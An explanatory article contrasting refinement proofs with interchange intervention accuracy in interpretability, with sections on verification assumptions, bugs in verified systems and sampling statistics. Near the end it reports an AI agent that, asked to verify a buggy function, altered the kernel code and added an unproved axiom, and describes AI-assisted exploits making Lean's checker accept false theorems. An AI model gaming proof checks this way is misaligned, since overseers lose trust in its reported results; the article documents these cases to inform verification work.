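# Refinement proofs and interchange intervention accuracy: what a proof about every input and an average over samples each establish

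## What is a refinement proof, and what is interchange intervention accuracy?

Engineers and scientists often have a detailed description and a simple description of the same system, and want to know whether the system behaves as the simple one predicts. In program verification, where computer scientists prove programs correct, the detailed description is a program and the simple one is its specification, a statement of what the program may do. In mechanistic interpretability, where researchers study the internal computations of trained neural networks, the detailed description is the network and the simple one is an algorithm that a researcher suspects the network has learned.

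In program verification, the standard check is a refinement proof, which shows that every execution of a program corresponds to an execution that the specification allows. In interpretability, it is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often a network's output matches the output expected from the algorithm after researchers overwrite part of the network's internal state. Both methods depend on a map from detailed states to simple ones, but their exact definitions do not support reading an IIA of 99 percent as a refinement proof with one percent missing.

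### Programs, specifications and refinement mappings

Verification treats a program as a state machine. A state machine has a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a next-state relation, which is the set of pairs (s, t) such that the machine may move from s to t in one step. An execution is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and in which each step is a pair in the next-state relation. Lamport (2008), in *Computation and State Machines*, argues that almost everything that computes can be described as a state machine, from Turing machines to networks of computers exchanging messages.

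For a C program, a state consists of the variables and their values, the contents of memory, the stack of unfinished function calls and the point that execution has reached. One state may have several permitted successors. This is how the model represents input, because a "read" instruction may set a memory location to any value. The modeller chooses the size of a step, so an assignment such as f = i * f can count as one step or as three (read i, read f, write f). The choice doesn't affect the output of a sequential program, but it can matter for a concurrent one, where another thread may act between the two reads.

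A specification is a state machine too, with fewer details. Lamport's simplest example is an hour clock, whose only variable cycles through the values 1 to 12. A more detailed machine has an hour and a minute, and advances the hour whenever the minute goes from 59 to 0. Does the second clock implement the first? Intuitively it does, since anyone who ignores the minutes sees an hour clock. A refinement mapping makes the intuition checkable. It is a function f from the states of the program to the states of the specification, with two conditions:

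1. f takes every initial state of the program to an initial state of the specification.
2. Whenever the program can step from s to t, either the specification can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) and f(t) are the same state.

The second alternative in condition 2 allows program steps that are too fine to appear in the specification, which computer scientists call stuttering steps. In the clock example, f drops the minute and keeps the hour. The step from 3:58 to 3:59 is a stuttering step because the hour stays at 3, while the step from 3:59 to 4:00 maps to the allowed step from 3 to 4. There are 59 stuttering steps between two changes of the hour. Two cases, minute below 59 and minute equal to 59, cover every step the detailed clock can take.

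The mapping f is usually more complicated. Suppose that two operations, A and B, must alternate. The specification has a control variable whose value is a when A comes next and b when B comes next. Lamport derives the two-phase handshake from this specification. In this hardware protocol, two devices share two wires, p and c, each carrying 0 or 1. The first device performs A when the wires carry equal values, and flips p. The second performs B when the values differ, and flips c. Neither wire alone determines the control variable, so f computes it from both, giving a if p = c and b otherwise. If the wires start out equal and the specification starts at a, condition 1 holds. An A step starts with the wires equal and leaves them unequal, so it maps to a step from a to b. Likewise, every B step maps to a step from b to a, so condition 2 holds.

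In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) include two further conditions in their formal definition. The mapping must leave the externally visible part of the state unchanged. Where the specification also requires that something eventually happen, the mapped executions must meet that requirement. A clock stuck at 3:00 forever passes conditions 1 and 2, because all its steps stutter. They prove that a program with such a mapping implements its specification, meaning that the specification allows every visible behaviour of the program. A refinement proof usually consists of giving f and proving that it meets the conditions; induction over steps then extends the correspondence to whole executions.

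A refinement proof fails if even one step violates condition 2. For example, suppose a faulty clock jumps from 7:59 to 9:00 but otherwise keeps perfect time. If it can start anywhere on the dial, it has 720 possible steps, one from each time of day, and 719 of them (99.86 percent) satisfy condition 2. The clock still does not refine the hour clock, because some of its executions go from 7 straight to 9.

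### Networks, algorithms and interchange interventions

A neural network computes its output in stages, and the numbers it produces along the way are its activations. To compare a network with an algorithm, interpretability researchers describe both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are quantities that a person would name, such as "the first two shapes match". Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and recomputing everything downstream. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that networks suit this treatment unusually well because a researcher can set their activations to any value, whereas nobody can precisely set the variables of a brain or an economy.

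An alignment map connects the algorithm to the network. It assigns part of the network's activations to each variable of the algorithm and translates values of that part into values of the variable. For intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues construct the translation by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and pairing the activations each input produces with the value the algorithm computes. If two inputs produce identical activations but the algorithm computes different values for them, those activations have no single translation, and the algorithm does not describe the network under that alignment.

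The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations aligned with some variable V in the algorithm, then runs the network on the base, replacing the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. The experimenter also runs the algorithm on the base, with V set to the value it takes on the source. If the algorithm is a correct account of the network, the two outputs should match.

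Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when simple and detailed model agree in this way without exception. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it as agreement for every input and every intervention, and remark that this ideal rarely obtains in practice. Hence the graded score. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it as follows. Write A(b, s) for the algorithm's output on base b after V has taken its value from source s, and N(b, s) for the network's output after the matching swap. Let κ be the function that turns the network's raw output into an answer (for a classifier, the class with the highest probability). With n possible inputs,

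IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1{ A(b, s) = κ(N(b, s)) },

where 1{…} equals 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it does not. The failure rate, ε, is one minus the IIA. The sum runs over ordered pairs, because a swap from s into b is a different test from a swap from b into s. When b and s are the same input the swap changes nothing, and the test reduces to an ordinary comparison of outputs.

For a realistic network n² is enormous, so researchers sample pairs at random and publish an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a typical workflow in which researchers sample a few thousand input pairs and a few thousand interventions, then report a single number. Asiaee treats the evaluation distribution, from which the inputs and interventions are drawn, as part of the claim. In one of his designs, a random mask selects each variable of the algorithm for swapping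 with probability p. At p = 0.1 the score covers mild disturbances and at p = 0.5 much more severe ones, so the two scores measure different properties of the same network. Researchers also use averages of this form to evaluate circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that they claim account for its behaviour on a task.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cautions that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the algorithm's output under the intervention, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph.

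### A network that is right on every input and scores 81.25 percent

Geiger and colleagues illustrate their formula with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two truth values, x₁ and x₂, with 1 for True and 0 for False, and should output True only if both are true. Its two hidden activations are H₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and H₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and it outputs True when H₁ + H₂ − 1 is positive. The hypothesised algorithm copies x₁ into a variable V₁ and x₂ into V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂". The alignment map pairs H₁ with V₁ and H₂ with V₂.

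| Input | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (T, F) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| (F, T) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (F, F) | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The network answers correctly on all four inputs. Those inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and swapping each of two variables gives 32 interchange tests. One test uses (F, T) as the base and (T, F) as the source, and swaps H₁. The algorithm has V₁ = True from the source and V₂ = True from the base, so it outputs True. But the network has H₁ = 0.45 and H₂ = 0.50, which gives −0.05, so it outputs False.

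Two other swaps of H₁ fail. Source (T, T) into base (F, T) gives 0.50 + 0.50 − 1, and source (T, F) into base (T, T) gives 0.45 + 0.55 − 1. Both come to exactly 0, so the network outputs False where the algorithm outputs True. The three mirror-image swaps of H₂ also fail. So 6 of the 32 tests fail, and the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 percent.

A network that answers every input correctly can still fail these tests because neither activation is a pure copy of one input. On (T, T) the two large weights contribute 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1, and the network reaches the threshold only because each activation also receives 0.05 from the other input. A swap can remove one or both of these small contributions. The resulting combinations of H₁ and H₂ are not reachable states, since no ordinary run produces them, so the defect never shows in the network's normal behaviour. A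 single training update on one such swap repaired the defect, and the adjusted network gives the same four answers and passes all 32 tests.

The figure of 81.25 percent depends on how outputs are read and how successes are counted. If an output of exactly 0 counted as True, only two tests would fail and the IIA would be 93.75 percent. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) count a pair of inputs as a success only if the outputs match for every variable of the algorithm. The six failures fall on six different ordered pairs, so by that count 10 of 16 pairs succeed and the same network scores 62.5 percent.

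An IIA describes a network, an algorithm and an alignment map together, so changing only the map can change the score. In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues build another network for the same task, whose two hidden activations are a 20-degree rotation of the inputs and whose threshold is 1.8. With V₁ and V₂ aligned to the individual activations, two of the 32 tests fail. If the experimenter undoes the rotation, swaps the resulting values and rotates back, all 32 succeed. Their method, distributed alignment search, searches for such rotations by gradient descent.

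### Maximum and mean

The 26 successes and 6 failures of the first network are a set of results, and averaging is only one way to summarise them. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition of approximate transformation with three ingredients left open: a function that compares the state of the simple model with the translated state of the detailed one, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that condenses the comparisons into one number. In symbols the measure is

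S over I drawn from P of Sim( τ(detailed model under I), simple model under ω(I) ),

where τ translates states, ω translates interventions, Sim is the comparison, P the distribution and S the statistic. Let Sim be 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, let S be the mean, and the result is IIA. Let Sim be a distance and S its maximum, and the result is the worst-case notion of Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. They call a simple model an approximate abstraction to within α if the distance stays at or below α for every allowed intervention in every context, a context being a setting of the inputs. At α = 0 this is exact abstraction. For a maximum the probabilities are irrelevant; all that counts is which cases are in the set.

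An example from *Causal Abstraction* shows how the mean and maximum distance between two models can differ. The detailed model adds two whole numbers. The simple model rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding, and its total should equal the true total rounded down in the same way. These two totals agree unless the last digits add up to ten or more, in which case they differ by 10. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, this happens for 45 of the 100 pairs, so the mean distance is 4.5, while the maximum is 10.

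Beckers and colleagues also define a mixed version, which takes the mean over contexts but the maximum over interventions. All three versions apply to the Boolean network, with a distance of 1 for each disagreement between outputs:

- The mean over all 32 tests is 6/32, or 0.1875, which is the failure rate.
- The mixed version is 0.5. One of the two worst interventions sets H₁ to 0.45, its value on (T, F), and this fails on two of the four bases.
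- The maximum is 1.

Whether to use the mean or the maximum error depends on the purpose. Beckers and colleagues make a good case for the mean, because an abstraction is often meant to leave out rare boundary cases. The ideal gas law, for example, may be meant only for gases at equilibrium, and someone who sets a room to 70°F does not have in mind a heater that superheats one corner and freezes the rest so that the average is 70°F. A mean under a realistic distribution gives such cases almost no weight. Verification is usually meant to catch them. If a forbidden step counts as an error of 1, the faulty clock has a mean error of 1/720 per step, but its maximum error of 1 disqualified it. A mean also gives little indication of where in the input space a hypothesis holds, and Li and colleagues object to IIA as a global summary for that reason.

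### The claim and the evidence for it

A claim can be about a maximum or a mean, and either kind can be supported by a proof or by a sample.

Checking every case counts as a proof, and it is feasible for a very small network. Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of one such network by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes as input and should output True if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable gives 81², or 6,561, combinations of base and source, and swapping both variables from two different sources gives 81³, or 531,441. Their code checks that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

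The Boolean network's figure of 81.25 percent also involves no sampling, since it covers all 32 possible tests, but it is still an average. Averages can be proved for some larger networks too. A single failure in a sample refutes a claim about every case, but successes don't prove the claim while any cases remain untested.

A refinement proof and a sampled IIA differ in both the claim and the evidence for it, so no single improvement turns one into the other. Drawing more pairs strengthens the evidence, but the claim is still about an average. Reporting the largest disagreement in the sample instead of the mean changes the claim but not the evidence.

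| | Evidence: proof or complete enumeration | Evidence: sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about every case | A refinement proof; the enumeration for the hand-built shape network | A search for counterexamples that has found none |
| Claim about an average | The Boolean network's 81.25 percent, over all 32 tests | IIA as researchers usually report it, from randomly drawn pairs |

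## What does a refinement proof cover, and what does it assume?

An operating system or a web server has no last step, so its executions can be of any length, and there are usually infinitely many. A refinement proof covers them all by induction. The main conditions on its mapping f concern only initial states (condition 1) and single steps (condition 2).

Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any execution of the program. By condition 1, f(s₀) is an initial state of the specification. If the specification allows the sequence f(s₀), …, f(sₙ), then by condition 2 it can either move from f(sₙ) to f(sₙ₊₁) or stay where it is, so it also allows f(s₀), …, f(sₙ₊₁). By induction, it allows the sequence for every n. The argument does not depend on the length of the execution or the number of states, and Abadi and Lamport explicitly allow machines with infinitely many states. Only a requirement that something eventually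 happen needs a separate argument.

### Invariants

Condition 2 is often too strict if it has to hold for every state the program can represent. Suppose a clock stores the hour in four bits, which gives 16 possible values, and computes the next hour by the rule "if the hour is 12, go to 1; otherwise add 1". It would go from 13 to 14, neither of which is an hour in the specification, but a clock that starts between 1 and 12 never reaches 13.

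The proof uses this fact through an invariant, which is a property that every initial state has and every step preserves. Here the property is "the hour is between 1 and 12". A step adds one to an hour below 12 and changes 12 to 1, so the hour stays in that range. By the same induction as before, every reachable state has the property, so condition 2 needs checking only for steps that start from states with the property. Interchange interventions are not restricted to reachable states.

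A property can be true of every reachable state and still be too weak to use as an invariant. "The hour is never 14" is true of this clock, but 13 has the property and its successor, 14, doesn't, so the induction fails. The verifier has to strengthen the property until every step from a state that has it leads to another state that has it. Much of the work in a large proof is finding such properties.

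The search for a mapping can also fail on a correct program. For example, a specification might pick a secret digit at the start and display it an hour later, while the program picks the digit only when it displays it. An observer couldn't tell them apart, but no function f works, because the program's state before the display doesn't determine which digit the specification is holding. A verifier can fix this by adding auxiliary variables, which don't affect what the program does. History variables record the program's past, and prophecy variables predict its future, in this case the digit. In the 1991 journal version of their paper, Abadi and Lamport prove that, under three technical conditions, if a program implements its specification, then a mapping exists once suitable variables are added. One of the conditions is that any finite visible history leaves the specification only finitely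 many possible hidden ones. A failed search for f is therefore weak evidence of a bug. But where the whole state is visible, f has to leave it unchanged, so a reachable step that violates condition 2 is an error in the program.

### One wrong step in 128

A seven-bit counter holds a number from 0 to 127. It should add 1 at each step and return from 127 to 0, but a faulty version goes from 127 to 1. The value is fully visible, so f is the identity. Of the faulty version's 128 possible steps, 127 (99.2 percent) satisfy condition 2.

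When it starts at 0, the faulty counter takes 127 correct steps and goes wrong at step 128. This is its only execution from 0, so 100 percent of executions from 0 fail. The counter is one ahead of the true count after the bad step and two ahead after the next lap, and it does not match the true count again until step 16,257. It shows the right value on 127 of the first 16,256 steps, or 0.8 percent.

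The wrong step makes the refinement proof fail because executions reach it. If a surrounding program resets the counter to 0 whenever it gets to 100, and the specification allows resets, then "the counter is at most 100" is an invariant, and the proof succeeds even though the defect remains.

Small error rates also compound when a computation has many steps. If each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, all n succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

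| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Independence is a strong assumption. For the counter, with one bad step in 128, the formula predicts that 37 percent of 128-step runs will have no failures, but every such run that starts from 0 contains one. If each of 100 steps fails in 1 percent of runs, the proportion of runs without a failure can be anything from 0 (every run contains exactly one failure) to 99 percent (all the failures occur in the same runs). A refinement proof does not assume anything about how failures cluster, because it rules out failure at every step from a state that satisfies the invariant.

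IIA usually scores a single forward pass, which is one computation from input to output. A language model makes about 100 such passes to write 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a score of 99 percent on single passes does not measure how well the hypothesised algorithm describes the whole sequence. Putting 0.99 into the formula would not give the text's error rate either, because a network can fail an interchange and still answer correctly. The Boolean network with an IIA of 81.25 percent, for example, answered every input correctly. To make a claim about sequences, researchers would have to specify what the hypothesised algorithm carries over from one pass to the next, and then score whole sequences.

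### Every execution of what?

A refinement proof shows that every execution of a mathematical model of the program is correct according to the written specification. Both the model and the specification can differ from what the user has in mind.

The best-documented example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which has full control of the hardware). Its developers have proved that its C code refines its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what they take for granted:

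- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper initial state. The developers thus assume the starting point of the induction.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory directly are either absent or well behaved, because a bad driver for one of them could overwrite the kernel.
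- The model includes every channel through which information can leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this, and the developers know it to be false, since the proof does not cover leaks through timing.
- The underlying logic is consistent, and the proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, has checked the proof correctly.

Virtual memory is partly proved and partly assumed. The developers proved a set of conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, but the proof assistant doesn't check that the set is complete. "You have to trust us", they write. The proof also used to assume that the compiler was correct. On some processor architectures, a tool now checks the compiled binary against the C code, so that assumption is no longer needed there.

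Some of the proved properties also hold only for certain platforms and configurations, according to seL4's overview of its proofs. A reply in the project's forum thread *Which code is verified?* says that the verification tools process large parts of the start-up code that nobody has proved anything about.

Most of these assumptions can be proved with enough work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, by reasoning about the 8,725 machine instructions in its compiled binary. AI agents helped them write 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days. They proved that every execution of a modelled RISC-V computer maintains the kernel's invariants. The theorem covers the boot code, the assembly code, direct memory access by devices and sudden power failures. Because the proof is about the binary,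 they do not have to trust the compiler, but they still have to trust the proof checker, the model of the computer and the wording of the theorem.

The last two both caused trouble. The official RISC-V model contained a bug that let one processor core restore a memory mapping that another core had just deleted, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it only because they couldn't prove an invariant. The wording problem came up late in the project. Their theorem that the file system survives crashes was vacuous, because it assumed that the machine restarts with a fresh disk instead of the disk as the crash left it. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that they hadn't read to the end. They found out when they asked an agent to archive the finished projects and it replied that this one was unfinished.

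To check the computer model, they ran short test programs on an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, and proved that the model allows each result they observed. The theorem about every execution therefore depends partly on a sample of tests. It doesn't cover any real hardware behavior that the model forbids and the tests never triggered.

### Bugs in verified software

Researchers have looked for bugs in verified programs, and where they found them helps show how much such gaps matter in practice.

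Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with exactly one meaning under the C standard. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

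One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith exposed six wrong-code bugs in its unverified front end. One made CompCert treat −1 as a large positive number when comparing it with a value of 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a 16-bit field, so CompCert emitted instructions that don't fit the hardware. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, caught them. After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found none of the middle-end bugs in CompCert, where the middle end contains the verified optimisations, that they had found in every other compiler.

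That last result comes from a sample of programs, and Csmith doesn't generate features such as floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers. But Csmith found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers, so the comparison is good evidence that the proof prevented such bugs.

Results are similar for distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months studying three verified research prototypes, IronFleet (whose developers had used state-machine refinement), Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing test cases, and using a tool that drops, duplicates and reorders network packets and makes disk operations fail.

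| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
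| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. One of them was in code that Verdi's tools generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each missing log entry. This is harmless in mathematics, where memory is unlimited, but the real program ran out of stack space when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to disable its detection of duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because their notion of correctness did not include that guarantee. Whether or not it counts as a bug, the proof would not have protected a client that relied on the guarantee.

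The most complete failure was in the tools. The prover shipped with incompatible libraries and crashed on startup, and the build tool treated the crash as a pass. In that state, the build tool would have certified any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

The zero in the bottom row is still impressive, because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. The same researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing totals, since those systems are much larger and have many more users, and three prototypes are a small sample. Their explanation for the zero is that a verified component can fail in a verified respect only if the program has a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

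AI agents have since made this kind of search much easier. In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of the library's main theorems is that for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so the testing agent, a Claude model, wouldn't know it was attacking verified code. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 105,823,818 tests on randomly mutated inputs.

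It found no memory error in the verified code, but it did find that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which no theorem covered. Such a file doesn't have to come from lean-zip's compressor, so the theorem about compressing and decompressing doesn't apply to it.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then reads its data into a space far too small for it. Every version of Lean up to that date had the bug.

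### The proof checker as a target

The seL4 developers think their assumptions about code and hardware are much more likely to cause trouble than an error in their proof assistant. They are probably right about proofs that people write in good faith. In 2026, however, people working with AI began finding ways to make Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accept false theorems.

With help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found a way for a malicious program running in the same process as Lean's kernel to get the kernel to accept a proof of False, from which any theorem follows, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July. The developers played this down because such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

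Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it relied on a different kernel bug, and Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. This bug was worse because it also got past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not share the bug but had an unrelated one, and Lean's notes of 28 July credit Kumar with showing that a single proof could exploit both. By 10 August Lean's developers had listed five soundness bugs in one release, two of which affected users of comparator.

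*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed that Lean 4.33.1 marked a few lines as a checked proof of that theorem. The fault was in a string function, not the kernel, so it matters for proofs that trust Lean's compiler.

These exploits cast little doubt on theorems that people proved honestly, since each one took deliberate effort, and seL4 relies on a different proof assistant. The risk is greater when an AI system writes the proof and its only goal is to get the checker to accept it. In a mild case, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify a function that contained a bug. The agent had not spotted the bug, and it altered the kernel's code and added a new axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Their build system lists every axiom the main theorem depends on, so a person can look for such additions.

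## How accurately does a sample measure the average itself?

A sampled IIA only estimates the true average over the evaluation distribution, so scoring a network twice on freshly drawn pairs usually gives two different numbers, whereas checking the same proof twice gives the same result. If a researcher draws 1,000 pairs independently and 990 succeed, the true average is probably within about one percentage point of 99 percent. The usual margin of error is too small if the pairs share inputs or the researcher fitted the alignment map to the score, as often happens in practice, or if the published number is the best of many.

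### Intervals for 1,000 independent pairs

Let θ be the true IIA and θ̂ the fraction of successes among n independently drawn pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any margin h,

P( |θ̂ − θ| > h ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nh²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for h gives the half-width of a confidence interval:

h = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. The confidence level is 95 percent, meaning that if many researchers each drew their own sample, at least 95 percent of their intervals would contain θ. Under this bound, reducing the half-width to one percentage point requires 18,445 pairs.

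Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the draws are independent and that each score lies between 0 and 1. It therefore gives the same half-width for a score of 50 percent as for one of 99 percent, although results near 99 percent vary much less. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the fact that each interchange test either succeeds or fails. It keeps every value of θ that would make a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, reasonably likely (2.5 percent or more each). For K successes, where K is neither 0 nor n, the endpoints are

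B⁻¹(0.025; K, n − K + 1) and B⁻¹(0.975; K + 1, n − K),

where B⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. *Beyond Hardware* (2026), a quantum-computing paper, gives the formula in this form.

| Successes in 1,000 | Hoeffding interval | Exact binomial interval |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 93.5% to 96.3% |
| 990 | 94.7% to 100% | 98.2% to 99.5% |

The exact interval for 990 successes corresponds to a failure rate between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. That range is narrow in percentage points, but its upper end is nearly four times its lower end.

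Many researchers use a shortcut based on the central limit theorem, θ̂ ± 1.96·√(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n). It works tolerably for 990 successes in 1,000 trials but badly for small samples. For example, Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether swapping part of a language model's activations between two addition problems also swaps the carried digit. In an early version of the model, the swap produced the predicted answer on 1 of 64 test pairs (1.6 percent). The shortcut gives an interval from −1.5 to 4.6 percent, which includes negative values, which are impossible. The exact interval runs from 0.04 to 8.4 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the shortcut with fewer than a few hundred data points.

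### A million pairs from 2,000 inputs

Just 1,000 bases and 1,000 sources combine into a million pairs, but those pairs aren't independent because many share a base or a source. If the network processes one base in an unusual way, that base may fail with hundreds of sources. For a score of 99 percent on a million pairs, the shortcut gives a margin of 0.02 percentage points, but it assumes independent draws.

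uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, used this design to compare circuits with the full models they came from. They warn that their million pairs are not independent and suggest counting them as 1,000 samples, which they acknowledge understates the information in them.

How much it understates depends on why pairs fail. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, works out the variance of an average over any table of rows and columns, such as customers and the films they rate. Here the rows are bases and the columns are sources. Owen writes each result as an overall mean, plus an effect of its row, plus an effect of its column, plus a remainder, with variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E². For N results, the variance of their average is

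(ν_A·σ_A² + ν_B·σ_B² + σ_E²) / N,

where ν_A is the average number of results that share a row with a given result (counting itself), and ν_B is the same for columns. In a full table of 1,000 by 1,000, both are 1,000. The row and column effects therefore average out only as fast as they would over 1,000 draws, and only the remainder benefits from the full million.

For a score of 99 percent, the formula gives:

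| Share of the variance due to bases and sources | Equivalent number of independent draws | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | ±0.02 points |
| 1% | 91,000 | ±0.06 points |
| 20% | 5,000 | ±0.28 points |
| 100% | 1,000 | ±0.62 points |

In the bottom row, ten of the 1,000 bases fail with every source and no other pair fails. Whether a pair fails then depends only on its base, so testing each base with 1,000 sources gives no more information than testing it with one. Even a 1 percent share makes the effective sample nine-tenths smaller than the apparent one.

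Resampling the pairs doesn't solve the problem. A standard bootstrap draws N results with replacement from the N observed, recomputes the average, repeats this many times and uses the spread of the averages as the margin. Owen shows that this understates the row and column parts of the variance by factors of roughly ν_A and ν_B, which were about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films in a Netflix dataset of film ratings. Owen's alternative resamples the rows and columns separately and keeps the results whose row and column were both drawn. It slightly overstates the variance, because its formula has ν + 2 in place of each ν and triples the remainder. A researcher with plenty of inputs can avoid the problem by using each input in only one pair, so that 1,000 pairs use 2,000 inputs.

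The same mistake is common in ordinary benchmarks, where researchers often sample several answers to one question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed that margins of error that allow for such clustering can be more than three times as wide as the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations. If the margin is three times as wide, the sample is only as precise as an independent sample one ninth its size.

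### Fitting the map to the score

All these intervals assume the alignment map was fixed before anyone drew the test pairs. Distributed alignment search instead fits the map to the score. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which extends the method, describes training the rotation to maximise IIA. The search has plenty of room to overfit, since choosing even one direction in a 768-dimensional activation space (the size in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model) means fitting 767 numbers. A score on the training pairs therefore partly measures how well the search adapted to those pairs, and no interval around the score corrects for that.

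Scoring the map on pairs that were not used to choose it avoids this problem. Dalton kept the 64 test pairs out of the fitting, so the low scores of 1.6 and 12.5 percent are fair but imprecise estimates for those maps.

Whether a test pair counts as new depends on what the map could have memorised. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) fitted flexible, non-linear maps to Pythia language models. The task was indirect object identification, where a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of the models had random weights and could not do the task. The training and test sets shared names but no sentences, and the maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on the random networks. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, they found no alignment for the random network they tested,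 but the trained version still reached 100 percent.

The first test correctly measured an average over sentences with familiar names, and a confidence interval around that average would have been correct too. But the result could be misread as an average over sentences in general.

Circuits have a similar problem, because researchers usually use data to select a circuit's components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write that circuit discovery results are "seldom reported with uncertainty estimates". For three tasks and three language models, they resampled the input data 100 times and reran the whole discovery procedure each time. On average, two circuits found this way had 56 percent of their connections in common (connections in both circuits, divided by connections in either). They tentatively suggest 80 percent as the minimum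 for calling a circuit stable. An interval around the score of one finished circuit doesn't include this variation, because it covers only the uncertainty in that circuit's score.

### Reporting the best, and stopping at a good moment

Researchers usually test several alignments, varying the layer, the random starting point and the size of the subspace. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard alignment search requires a manual search over the size. If the published score is the highest of those obtained, it is probably higher than that alignment's true average.

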